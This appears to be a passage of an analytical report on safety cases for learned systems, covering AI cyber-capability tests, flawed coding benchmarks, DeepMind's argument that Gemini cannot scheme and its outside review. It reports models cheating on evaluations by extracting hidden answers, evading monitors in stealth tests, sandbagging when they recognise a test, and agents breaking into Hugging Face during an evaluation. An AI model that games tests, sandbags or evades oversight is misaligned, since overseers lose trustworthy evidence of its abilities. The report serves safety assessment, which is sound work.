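Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to assign probabilities to part of the Goemans template. They chose the branch on novel attacks and made its claim more specific: the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline. They allow one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown.

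Each of these three claims rests on a piece of evidence and on an assumption that the evidence is sound. Adding the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay makes seven parts. If the parts are independent and each is true with probability $p$, then

$$p^7 = 0.95 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 0.95^{1/7} \approx 0.993$$

A team therefore needs 99.3% confidence in every part to have 95% confidence in this small fragment. Barrett and colleagues assign the parts illustrative confidence levels of 60% to 90%, which give only 17% confidence in the whole fragment. In a case with 100 independent parts, a team would need about 99.95% confidence in each to reach 95% overall.

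Independence is a strong assumption here, since the same people and budget may support detection, revision and shutdown. If all seven parts were certain to be true together or false together, 95% confidence in each would be enough. Confidence of 99.3% in each is enough however the parts are related, because the chance that at least one is false is then at most seven times 0.7%, or about 5%.

The calculation also penalises careful authors, because any extra part that carries doubt lowers the result, even if it only states an assumption that a less careful author would have left unsaid. Barrett and colleagues therefore see the figures mainly as a way to compare arguments and find weak points. They also suggest supporting one claim with several different arguments, so that it can still hold if one of them fails.

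Barrett and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to estimate how likely each of the eight defeaters was to hold. Fifty copies of the model, in roles such as economist or policy analyst, gave estimates over up to five rounds and received a summary of the answers between rounds. The estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven defeaters and 19% for the one about a scheming model. These figures are only illustrative. Barrett and colleagues call the method experimental and expect further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of the defeaters. The estimates varied little when they repeated the procedure, but fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake.

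The same paper's checklist of defeaters is more useful in practice. Its 19 questions fall into four groups: faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, missing interactions with other systems, and cognitive biases. One question is whether key terms keep their meaning, since "uplift" might have a stricter sense at the top of the argument than further down. Another is whether the team has looked for evidence against its claim. In the accompanying example, the team notices it has picked a particularly hard proxy task and replaces it with an easier one.

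The checklist includes a general question about whether the evaluation methods are reliable, but none about whether the answers were in the model's training data, whether the scoring rejects correct solutions, or whether the developer has changed the model since the test. All three had become practical problems by 2026.

### The cyber-range results of 2026

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks and defence. AISI uses two to test models. One, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder.

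In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. The model completed the whole simulated attack in the range "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI reported that a later version of the model had completed it in six of ten. That version was also the first model to complete the other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

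With only ten attempts each, the rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement. Two equally good versions would produce a difference at least this large in the same direction about 18% of the time. But a single success refutes a claim that a model *cannot* complete the attack, so the exact rate matters less.

Ten failures are also poor evidence of inability. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts would fail all ten about 11% of the time, and an attacker who tried it ten more times would have an 89% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 attempts in a row to fail, as in the calculation for the camera sensor.

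The template's threshold was the score of an actual apprentice, which is much lower than a complete attack. Mythos Preview solved more than 85% of AISI's "Apprentice" tasks, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?*, and several other leading models did about as well. These results are not directly comparable to the threshold, because AISI's label describes the difficulty of the tasks. Still, a developer would find it hard to argue from such results that the model cannot raise a non-expert to the apprentice level.

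There are reasons not to read too much into the cyber-range results. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* stresses that in the April tests the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 does about as well on various cyber benchmarks. This may show that Anthropic exaggerated how special its model was, but it doesn't support a claim that the model cannot help with cyberattacks, because another model's similar performance doesn't make Mythos less capable.

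### OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI classifies its models under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown weaknesses in many well-defended real systems and develop working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

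In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming model Astra, although it had placed all earlier models at High or below. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold.

By August, the available tests no longer justified the claim that Astra lacked the capability, although the claim might still have been true. "We cannot rule it out" expresses an undercutting doubt of this kind. In September, the evidence rebutted the claim. A developer who gives up an inability argument only after the capability is proven has therefore waited too long.

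OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company had significantly strengthened its protections because of the model's capability. In the template's terms, the argument now rested on control instead of inability. Elicitation remains important, but evaluators must now use it to find out whether users can get around the safeguards.

Safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. The inability argument did not have this drawback, which is one reason for a developer to keep using it.

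### How an inability claim expires

A test result applies to one version of a model, with particular tools and a particular computing budget. To show the effect of the budget, AISI plots the number of completed steps against the amount of text the model processes, up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). A model that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one, and computing tends to get cheaper.

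The defeaters about enhancement and private data covered ways a model could become more dangerous after its test without any change by its developer. They did not cover the most direct route, in which the developer trains the model further and keeps its name. AISI points this out after testing the newer Mythos checkpoint. A safety case for "Mythos Preview" that did not specify the checkpoint could have stayed in force after the developer replaced the model it described.

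The template also concentrates on models that help people carry out attacks. Goemans and colleagues recommend later work on models that attack by themselves, but call this capability speculative. Less than two years later, AISI was measuring it and OpenAI had built its Critical level around it. None of the eight defeaters covers a model that needs no human attacker, so the paper mentions this gap only in its suggestions for further research.

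The template requires a procedure for revising the case when circumstances change. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likewise describes a safety case as a document maintained from the start of development until the system goes out of service. For an inability claim, this could mean stating in advance what would end it, such as any further training, a large increase in the computing budget, or a comparable model's success on a task used to support the claim. These triggers would work like the indicators for automated cars, except that some would depend on other companies' products.

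Revision works only while the developer controls the model. Once a model's weights (the numbers needed to run it) are published, the developer cannot take the copies back. An inability claim about such a model has to hold for as long as people use those copies, even against enhancements that nobody has invented yet.

### Leaked problems and faulty tests

Test scores can also be wrong when they are measured. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. The model must fix each problem by changing the code, and hidden automatic tests check the result. The benchmark measures general programming, not cyberattacks, but OpenAI uses progress in general programming to inform its Preparedness Framework. Any test with public problems and automatic scoring could have the same flaws as SWE-bench Verified.

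OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the benchmark, that an earlier model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these problems. Three experts had already checked every problem in the benchmark when OpenAI created it in 2024.

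In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In one case, they required a function name that the description never mentioned, so a working program that used another name failed. In a further 18.8% of problems, the tests checked for features the description did not request. For example, one description asked for a single repair, but the tests covered three.

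The auditors found about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9%. The 59.4% flaw rate does not apply to the other 362 problems, because the auditors chose problems that a model often failed.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems or their solutions during training. It used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in conversations of up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some problems, and one needed only a problem's identification number to do so.

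These two faults interact, because knowing the real repair can help a model pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the description did not clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the option from the project's release notes.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's problems are broken too. Some tests were too strict, and others checked so little that incomplete repairs passed. The best model passed 80.3% of the problems, so it must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. OpenAI notes that such flaws can misrepresent safety cases.

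### Three time horizons for one model

Even when the test problems are sound, evaluators have to decide what counts as a solution. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 software tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR reports a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

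METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
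|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model, so it is not a neutral compromise. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

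METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. METR also discloses that OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. It says this did not change any of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The template proposes outside validation to address biased task choice, but that validation is weaker when the outsider depends on the developer for both data and permission to publish.

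How evaluators should score cheating depends on the claim being tested. Counting it as failure makes sense if a company wants to know whether a model can do honest programming work, but can hide relevant evidence if the claim is that the model cannot help with cyberattacks. Finding a hole in a test environment is a small act of hacking. Counting that exploit as success on a task of many hours would also be wrong, because the shortcut may have been easy. Evaluators should report it separately, as possible evidence that the model can help with cyberattacks.

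### The direction of error

An error in a score is dangerous when it makes the system look safer than it is. This happens when the score is too high for a pedestrian detector or too low for an inability claim.

| Fault in the test | Effect on the score | Claim of competence | Claim of inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the answers | Too high | Dangerous | Usually cautious |
| Tests accept incomplete answers | Too high | Dangerous | Usually cautious |
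| Tests reject correct answers | Too low | Cautious | Dangerous |
| Testers make too little effort at elicitation | Too low | Cautious | Dangerous |

Let $a$ be the share of problems that a model can really solve. Suppose that it passes a share $l$ of the test only because of leaks, and that a separate share $b$ has tests that reject every correct answer. If the remaining problems are of ordinary difficulty, the score is

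$$s = l + (1 - l - b)\,a$$

Suppose a developer must give up the inability claim if its model scores above 50%. A model with a true ability of 55% should exceed this limit. But if 16% of the tests reject correct answers and no answers have leaked, it scores 0.84 × 55%, or about 46%, and the developer wrongly keeps the claim. A weaker model with a true ability of 46% should stay below the limit. If 10% of the answers have leaked and the tests are sound, it scores 10% + 0.9 × 46%, or about 51%, and the developer adds unnecessary safeguards.

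When both faults are present, they partly cancel. For the stronger model with 16% faulty tests, leaks would have to affect nearly 20% of the problems to bring the score back to 55%. A plausible score therefore doesn't show that the test is sound, and a developer who knows only that "the benchmark has problems" cannot tell whether the score is too high or too low.

Leaked test answers do not always bias an inability claim towards caution. The template compares the model with people who can search the internet. If those people also find the published answers, their score rises, which raises the limit the model must stay below. A developer can also use a known leak as an excuse to dismiss an alarming score as memorised when it partly reflects real ability. Testing the model on new, private problems of the same difficulty would settle this.

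The direction of error also determines which results to check first. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified by looking at problems that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct answers but would mostly miss tests that accept wrong ones. A team should therefore check a sample of successes if it claims the model is competent, and the failures if it claims inability. For each failure, it should determine whether the model lacked the ability, the test was faulty or a better prompt would have been enough.

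## The claim that a model cannot scheme, and its outside review

A model schemes when it intentionally and covertly pursues an objective that its developers did not intend. For example, a model that writes code for a company might quietly weaken the company's security while appearing to do its job. Honest mistakes and open refusals are not scheming.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Phuong and colleagues set it out in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. With an inability claim, the developer does not have to show that the model has no hidden objectives, which is harder. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) discussed an outside review of the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

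### Two capabilities that severe harm would need

The top claim is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it had objectives its developers did not intend. The argument depends on two capabilities defined in Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025): stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness, the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs.

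Let $H$ stand for "the model can cause severe harm", $S$ for "it has the stealth of the most skilled humans" and $A$ for "it has at least basic situational awareness". The argument is then

$$H \Rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg(S \land A), \qquad \text{so} \quad \neg H$$

DeepMind argues that the model cannot cause severe harm because doing so requires both capabilities, and the model does not have both. The argument is logically valid, and DeepMind needs to show only that one of the two capabilities is missing.

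The claim that harm requires both comes from threat modelling and earlier literature. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which reuses the argument, lists three threats a model could pose, namely sabotage of code, research or decisions. The high bar for stealth is based on a comparison with employees. If ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, a model under similar oversight would need the same skill.

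### Sixteen tests

Five tests measure stealth. In each, the testers give the model a devious objective to achieve without raising suspicion. In one test, the model must resolve as many customer support tickets as it can. It can resolve more by breaking the company's rules, but only if an overseer does not catch it. The testers compare its score with those of people who did the same task.

The other eleven tests measure situational awareness. Many check whether the model realises it has to change its own settings. For example, it may need to switch off a swear-word filter before it can write an angry email.

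DeepMind gave the model 50 attempts at each test, with software that made it reason step by step and reflect on its plans. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its best awareness result was 42%, on a test where it had to give itself access to more tools. It rarely succeeded on three of the stealth tests, but it succeeded about 44% of the time on the Decision Sabotage test and about 35% on the Oversight Pattern test, which is similar to human performance. The testers observed that the model often failed to find a credible strategy and had trouble with long plans.

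Zero successes in 50 attempts support a success rate below about 6% with 95% confidence, by the formula used for the camera sensor. A model used throughout a company would have far more than 50 opportunities for sabotage, although a failed attempt might expose it.

DeepMind ran these tests on a preview version labelled 03-25, but its conclusion covers versions up to 06-17. The cyberattack tests had the same problem. According to Barrett and colleagues, the safety case extends its claim to "immediate successors" within four months but specifies no measurable change that would end the claim sooner.

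### Doubts from inside and outside

The six members of the review team each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety arguments that Bloomfield had helped develop.

The team's members first studied the method, then read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's opinion. The team then examined the scope of the top claim and the logic of every step. It wrote its own description of the deployed system, checked the cited literature and weighed the test results. It also wrote three counter-cases. A counter-case is a structured argument that the safety case does not justify its conclusion, and it does not have to show that harm will happen.

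The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the bias of authors who already believe in their case. They listed 20 defeaters and marked ten of them as already noted by DeepMind.

| Part of the argument | Doubts that DeepMind had noted | Doubts that the reviewers added |
|---|---|---|
| The top claim | None | It covers every harm from a misaligned model, but the argument covers only scheming |
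| Harm requires both capabilities | A model may need less stealth than a person because it is faster, has more opportunities or has superhuman skills elsewhere. Its oversight may also be weaker | One capability alone may be enough. The deployment may supply information or access that the model would otherwise have to find. The cited experts do not agree on how much awareness harm requires. The case assumes that oversight works |
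| The model lacks one or both | The tests may be too hard or too specific. The human results are few and noisy. Poor elicitation, sandbagging or evaluation awareness may have lowered the scores | The tests examine the model without the tools and memory it would have in use. The awareness tests are narrow. The pass threshold is arbitrary |

Half of DeepMind's own doubts are about the tests, and half are about the comparison between models and employees. Seven of the reviewers' ten additions are about the top claim or the theory about the two capabilities. A plausible reason is that people who design tests know their tests' weaknesses well but seldom question the claim that motivated them. The division is not quite exact, since DeepMind itself had called some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary".

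DeepMind expected its case to hold in the near future despite the doubts it listed. It did not estimate the risk that each doubt leaves or explain why that risk is acceptable. The doubts are therefore neither refuted nor properly accepted as residual doubts, so the reviewers consider the case incomplete.

### Two accidents as counterexamples

The reviewers looked for cases where people caused severe harm without unusual stealth. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate that this cost the UK economy up to £2.3 billion. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

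At both companies, a single change made by honest mistake passed the ordinary checks and reached a system where it could do great damage. A deliberate change disguised as a mistake could presumably do the same, and disguising one change takes much less skill than deceiving a company for months. The accidents therefore cast doubt on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and so on the claim that a model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause it.

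Whether the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures refute the premise depends on what counts as severe. The safety case doesn't define the term, so the reviewers set their own threshold at losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. By that standard the CrowdStrike failure is a counterexample, but Knight Capital's loss is less than half of $1 billion. In another paper, DeepMind describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and leaves the exact threshold to society. DeepMind could reasonably answer that a day of crashed computers doesn't meet that description. But then the claim doesn't cover harms on the scale of the CrowdStrike failure, which many readers of "could not cause severe harm" would expect it to include.

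The support for the other requirement, situational awareness, is also weaker than it looks. DeepMind cites two works as evidence of expert consensus that a misaligned model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. The reviewers found that one of these works also discusses failures that don't require it, such as a model learning to collect its reward in a way its developers did not want.

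### What the test results support

The reviewers weighed the tests by asking how much more likely the results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They chose from five grades: strong, moderate, weak or neutral support, and evidence against the claim. They gave no numbers because numerical estimates are subjective and the tests overlap.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
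| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming requires | Moderate |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

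The results moderately support narrow claims about how the model performed on these tests, but only weakly support the claims about deployment that the safety argument depends on.

The reviewers' first counter-case, on the unjustified use of evaluations, gives most of the reasons. It has six parts, any one of which would be enough if it were strong. One is that the awareness tests have little variety. Nine of the eleven pose the same problem, in which the model must notice that it cannot finish its task without editing a configuration file. The other two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. Barrett and colleagues therefore count about three distinct tests.

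DeepMind's own account of situational awareness includes knowing facts about language models, using those facts to reach a goal, and seeking new information. The safety case does not argue that the tests cover all of these. Each test also takes place in a single session, but a deployed model with memory could learn about its surroundings over many sessions.

The stealth tests are more varied, but only two of the five give DeepMind's claim much support. One requires the model to find a chance to act against its instructions, remove the traces and avoid detection afterwards. The other requires it to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor does not detect it. A model with excellent stealth should have done better on both. The model also did badly on a third test, but that test requires a long strategy, so poor planning could explain the failure. The reviewers count the other two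 tests, Decision Sabotage and Oversight Pattern, as weak evidence against the claim. Decision Sabotage measures persuasion more than stealth.

Another part of the counter-case is that the awareness tests record actions, so testers have to infer what the model understood. A model that leaves the configuration file alone may not have realised that the file matters, or it may have realised this but lacked the persistence or skill to change the file, or decided not to. Two further parts are arguments that behavioural tests alone, however good, could not support a claim of this kind. The last part, sandbagging, raises a doubt that did not arise in the earlier cases.

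### A system that can react to its test

A language model can infer that it is being tested from the wording of a task or from suspiciously simple surroundings, an ability called evaluation awareness. It may then sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly, or it may become more careful or try harder. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, processes the same image in the same way during a test and on the road, although its test images may be unlike those it receives on the road.

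This differs from an ordinary mismatch between test data and use because the tested system creates the difference. Developers could copy a task exactly from deployment and still get misleading results if something else showed the system that it was being tested.

For an inability claim about scheming, the problem is also circular. A misaligned model that wants its developers to trust it has a reason to sandbag, or deliberately fail, these tests. Doing so convincingly takes situational awareness to recognise the test and stealth to conceal its ability. The results are therefore most trustworthy when the model lacks the capabilities the tests are supposed to measure. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind lists sandbagging as a limitation but then treats the results as reliable, without a method for detecting sandbagging or an estimate of its effect.

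DeepMind's own data provide some evidence against blanket sandbagging by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that wanted to appear incapable on every test would have had little reason to succeed more than 40% of the time on Decision Sabotage or on the test about access to tools. These successes do not rule out selective sandbagging, and a later model might behave differently.

### How sandbagging weakens a failed test

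Invented numbers illustrate the effect. Suppose a model without the dangerous capabilities fails a test with probability 0.95, and a model that has them and tries its best fails with probability 0.05. The likelihood ratio of a failure is then 0.95/0.05 = 19 in favour of inability. Someone who first thought the two possibilities equally likely should be 95% confident after a failure that the model is incapable.

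Now suppose that a capable model withholds effort with probability 0.3, in which case it certainly fails. Its total probability of failing is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.335, and the ratio falls to

$$\frac{0.95}{0.335} \approx 2.8$$

The same person should now be only about 74% confident. The model's score has not changed, but it has lost most of its value as evidence.

Adding more tests of the same kind does not fix this problem. If a model that tries its best fails five independent tests, the ratio is 19⁵, or about 2.5 million. If a capable model decides once, with probability 0.3, to fail all five, the ratio is about 0.95⁵/0.3, or 2.6. This is slightly lower than the ratio for one test because an incapable model occasionally passes by luck, while a sandbagging model never does. If a capable model sandbags with probability $s$, the ratio cannot exceed $1/s$, however many tests are run. To keep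 the ratio for a single test above 10, a team would have to show that $s$ is below about 5%.

A safety case that avoids the question of alignment cannot defend its test results by arguing that the model is probably aligned and so has no reason to sandbag. Suppose 5% of capable models are misaligned and 60% of those would sandbag. Then $s$ is 3% across all capable models, and the ratio is about 12. But DeepMind's top claim is about what the model could do "even if it was misaligned", so the argument has to use 60%, which gives a ratio of about 1.5.

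### Measurements of evaluation awareness

Researchers can look for evaluation awareness in what a model writes while it reasons. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes an automated system that places models in simulated many-step tasks. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of the scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor tried to provoke them. Gemini 3 models produced notably more reasoning related to scheming than Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that they were in a test, which usually made them behave more safely but sometimes contributed to misbehaviour.

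*Models may behave worse when eval aware* also found effects in both directions. Some models took harmful actions after reasoning clearly that the scenario was not real. Anthropic's system card (its published safety report) for a Claude Opus model describes the opposite pattern. The model misbehaved less often when it stated that it was in a test, and more often when researchers adjusted its internal activity so that it mentioned tests less.

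These experiments measure what models tend to do, whereas DeepMind's safety case relies on tests of what a model is able to do. To appear safe, a model must behave well on the first kind of test and fail the second. A team therefore cannot use 2–3% or 8% as the probability of sandbagging in the formula, but it also cannot assume that probability is zero, because the experiments show that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour.

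A developer could apply the same intervention to the sixteen tests. If Gemini's scores rose when researchers suppressed signs of evaluation awareness, that would be evidence of sandbagging. If they stayed the same, sandbagging would be less likely but still possible, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Anthropic acknowledges on its Alignment Science Blog that its checks are far from enough to rule out subtler forms of evaluation awareness, and that simulated deployments never perfectly match real ones.

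### DeepMind's response and later use of the argument

DeepMind had little direct contact with the reviewers. Mary Phuong, the safety case's first author, clarified the top claim before they started, and the reviewers took her to mean that its broad wording was intentional. DeepMind could also comment on a draft near the end, but the published review does not report any comments.

The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was research or part of a decision to deploy, so one defence of it is that they judged research by deployment standards. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a short document that DeepMind publishes with the model, cites the safety case. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 calls its levels for misalignment exploratory and "intended for illustration only". The reviewers also say that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field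 and are not peculiar to DeepMind.

In November 2025, before the review appeared, Google DeepMind applied the same argument to Gemini 3 Pro. The model solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests, although DeepMind's report elsewhere mentions five stealth tests. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the level of concern. The tests informed this assessment, but DeepMind had not announced in advance what score would be too high. It said it did not tie the tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk because the method was still new.

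*Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* says that DeepMind reported better results on misalignment for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but judged it too inconsistent to reach the level. The commentary criticizes DeepMind for giving no details. Without them, an outside reviewer could not repeat the analysis of the sixteen tests.

Google DeepMind has since added a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness to its framework, separate from the critical levels for AI research. The new version is dated 17 April 2026, ten days before the review, so the addition is not evidence of a response to the review.

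### Eleven doubts in a follow-up study

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) tries to apply DeepMind's argument to RobotCorp, an imaginary robot maker that wants Gemini 2.5 to write its code. It lists eleven defeaters for the claim that the model cannot scheme and resolves none of them.

| Defeater | Severity |
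|---|---|
| Unless harm arises without any stealth | Moderate |
| Unless "basic situational awareness" is so vague that testers can interpret it to suit the result they want | Moderate |
| Unless the model uses strategies that no human would use | Structural |
| Unless abilities that humans lack let it avoid oversight without human-level stealth | Moderate |
| Unless it tries one configuration after another and succeeds without understanding its situation | Moderate |
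| Unless the stealth tests are unrealistic or also measure other abilities | Moderate |
| Unless the awareness tests are too narrow or overlook sandbagging | Moderate |
| Unless the model recognises the test and adjusts its behaviour | High |
| Unless a flaw in the test method affects the results for both capabilities | High |
| Unless noisy human results make the comparison on stealth unreliable | Moderate |
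| Unless tools, memory and accumulated context give the model stealth that it lacked in the tests | High |

The doubt about a shared flaw matters because DeepMind's argument seems to contain a safety margin. If harm requires both capabilities, the argument fails only when the model has both. Suppose, with invented figures, that each set of tests has a 20% chance of missing a capability the model has. If the errors are independent, the chance of missing both is 4%. If sandbagging causes the errors, a model that hides one capability will probably hide the other too, so the chance of missing both is close to 20%. Two sets of behavioural tests then provide little more protection than one.

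The table also includes a doubt that is not in the review's list of 20. A model that tries every setting could get around a restriction without any awareness of its situation. An awareness test would then overstate the model's awareness, which is normally a cautious error for a claim that a model is unable to scheme. But it would also show that a model can do some of the damage without the awareness that DeepMind's argument treats as necessary.

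The RobotCorp study describes a plan to remove the inability argument from future versions of its safety case. It also predicts that such arguments will stop being viable for the most capable models. As evidence, it cites the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in July 2026, when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

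## How the search for defeaters changes for learned systems

In each of the seven cases, one doubt did more than the others to weaken the claim.

| System | Claim | Doubt that mattered most | How it came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera sensor | The sensor has the property that the vehicle needs | Unless there is no valid way to get from test results to a reliability figure | The authors' own review | Left |
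| Pedestrian detector (SMIRK) | The camera component meets its safety requirements | Unless the anomaly detector rejects people in unfamiliar clothes | Test results for separate groups | Left |
| Traffic-sign recogniser | It reads signs reliably when their appearance changes | Unless real changes differ from simulated ones | Tests with real photographs and stickers | Reduced for some conditions |
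| Sepsis alarm | It warns clinicians before they suspect sepsis | Unless the score rises only after they have begun to act | Outside validation | Reduced in the second version |
| Automated cars | They crash rarely, so they are safe enough | Unless they fail regularly in a situation too rare to affect the average | Incidents | Reduced at best |
| AI model and cyberattacks | The model cannot help attackers | Unless the testers did not bring out its full capability | The authors' own list, then repeated tests | Left, and OpenAI gave up the claim for Astra |
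| AI model and scheming | The model cannot scheme | Unless it recognises the tests and adjusts its behaviour | The developer's own list and an outside review | Left |

Nobody completely removed the main doubt in any of these cases. Most of the doubts are about whether test results hold in real use.

Three of the seven arguments, the one for the camera sensor and the two for AI models, came with a written list of defeaters, and in each case the main doubt was on the list. In the other four, the main doubt emerged from test results, other people's research or, for Waymo, a car driving past a stopped school bus. Seven hand-picked cases cannot prove that lists work. Writing a doubt down did not resolve it, but it showed readers where the argument was weak.

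The three fields also differ in what makes the search hard. In car perception, the correct answer is usually easy to get, because a person can look at an image and see whether it contains a pedestrian, but roads produce more kinds of situation than anyone can list. In medicine, even the correct answer is in dispute, as the three definitions of sepsis showed. Clinicians' actions also affect the records that both the alarm and its evaluators use, so it is hard to separate the model's contribution from the staff's.

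With frontier AI models, the system under test keeps changing, a low score is often the reassuring result, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

### Seven additions to the search

Reviewers usually look for defeaters by going through the argument. Barrett and colleagues found those for the imaginary company RobotCorp by trying to make the argument logically sound, going through the doubts inherited from the separate argument about the AI model, and noting further doubts while drafting. This work is still necessary for a learned system, but several of the doubts in the table come from how someone collected the data or ran the test. The cases support seven additions to the search.

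1. Follow the history of the data as well as the structure of the argument. For each item, ask who recorded it, when and why. The sepsis alarm's inputs included orders from doctors who already suspected sepsis, and a reviewer who read only the argument would not have noticed.

2. Turn each doubt into a test with a threshold, and set the threshold before running the test. "Unless the recogniser misses signs in snow" became useful once someone added snow and measured the miss rate. Without a threshold, a team that wants to release its product can explain away almost any result.

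3. Ask for results by situation. Good averages concealed the construction worker and the school buses. Some groups will look bad by chance, however: a team that checks 40 independent groups, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has an 87% chance of at least one. It should therefore confirm a bad result on new data.

4. Check whether pieces of evidence share data, a proxy or a test harness (the software that runs and scores the tests). DeepMind's tests of stealth and of situational awareness look like two separate barriers, but sandbagging could defeat both at once.

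5. State the direction of each possible error. A test that rejects correct answers makes a claim of competence more cautious and a claim of inability more dangerous.

6. Set conditions under which a settled doubt reopens. Bloomfield and colleagues describe defeaters as a transient phenomenon: a team refutes them during development and keeps them only as commentary for later reviewers. This suits a system that stays the same. A Waymo update removed the grounds for trusting the cars near school buses by changing a different function.

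7. If the model can recognise a test, ask whether the result would differ if it did. If so, more tests of the same kind add little, and the team needs another type of evidence.

Together these additions will produce more doubts than most teams have time to resolve. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* argues that prioritizing them is especially important because frontier AI develops so quickly. Teams could sensibly start with doubts that are easy to test and would stop the release if confirmed.

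### A worked example: an alarm for gas leaks

In this invented example, a chemical company wants to use a learned component to detect gas leaks by sound. Microphones around the plant send short clips to a neural network, which closes the supply valve when it detects escaping gas. The company claims that the system detects at least 95% of leaks within 30 seconds. Its evidence is that the network detected 96% of the leaks in a set of test recordings.

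The team first examines the history of the recordings. Real leaks are rare, so the company simulated them by releasing compressed air through drilled nozzles. It recorded these releases during maintenance, when the pumps were off, but made the recordings without leaks while the plant was running. The network could therefore score well by detecting whether the pumps were on. The developers also cut each release into several clips and divided the clips at random between the training and test sets.

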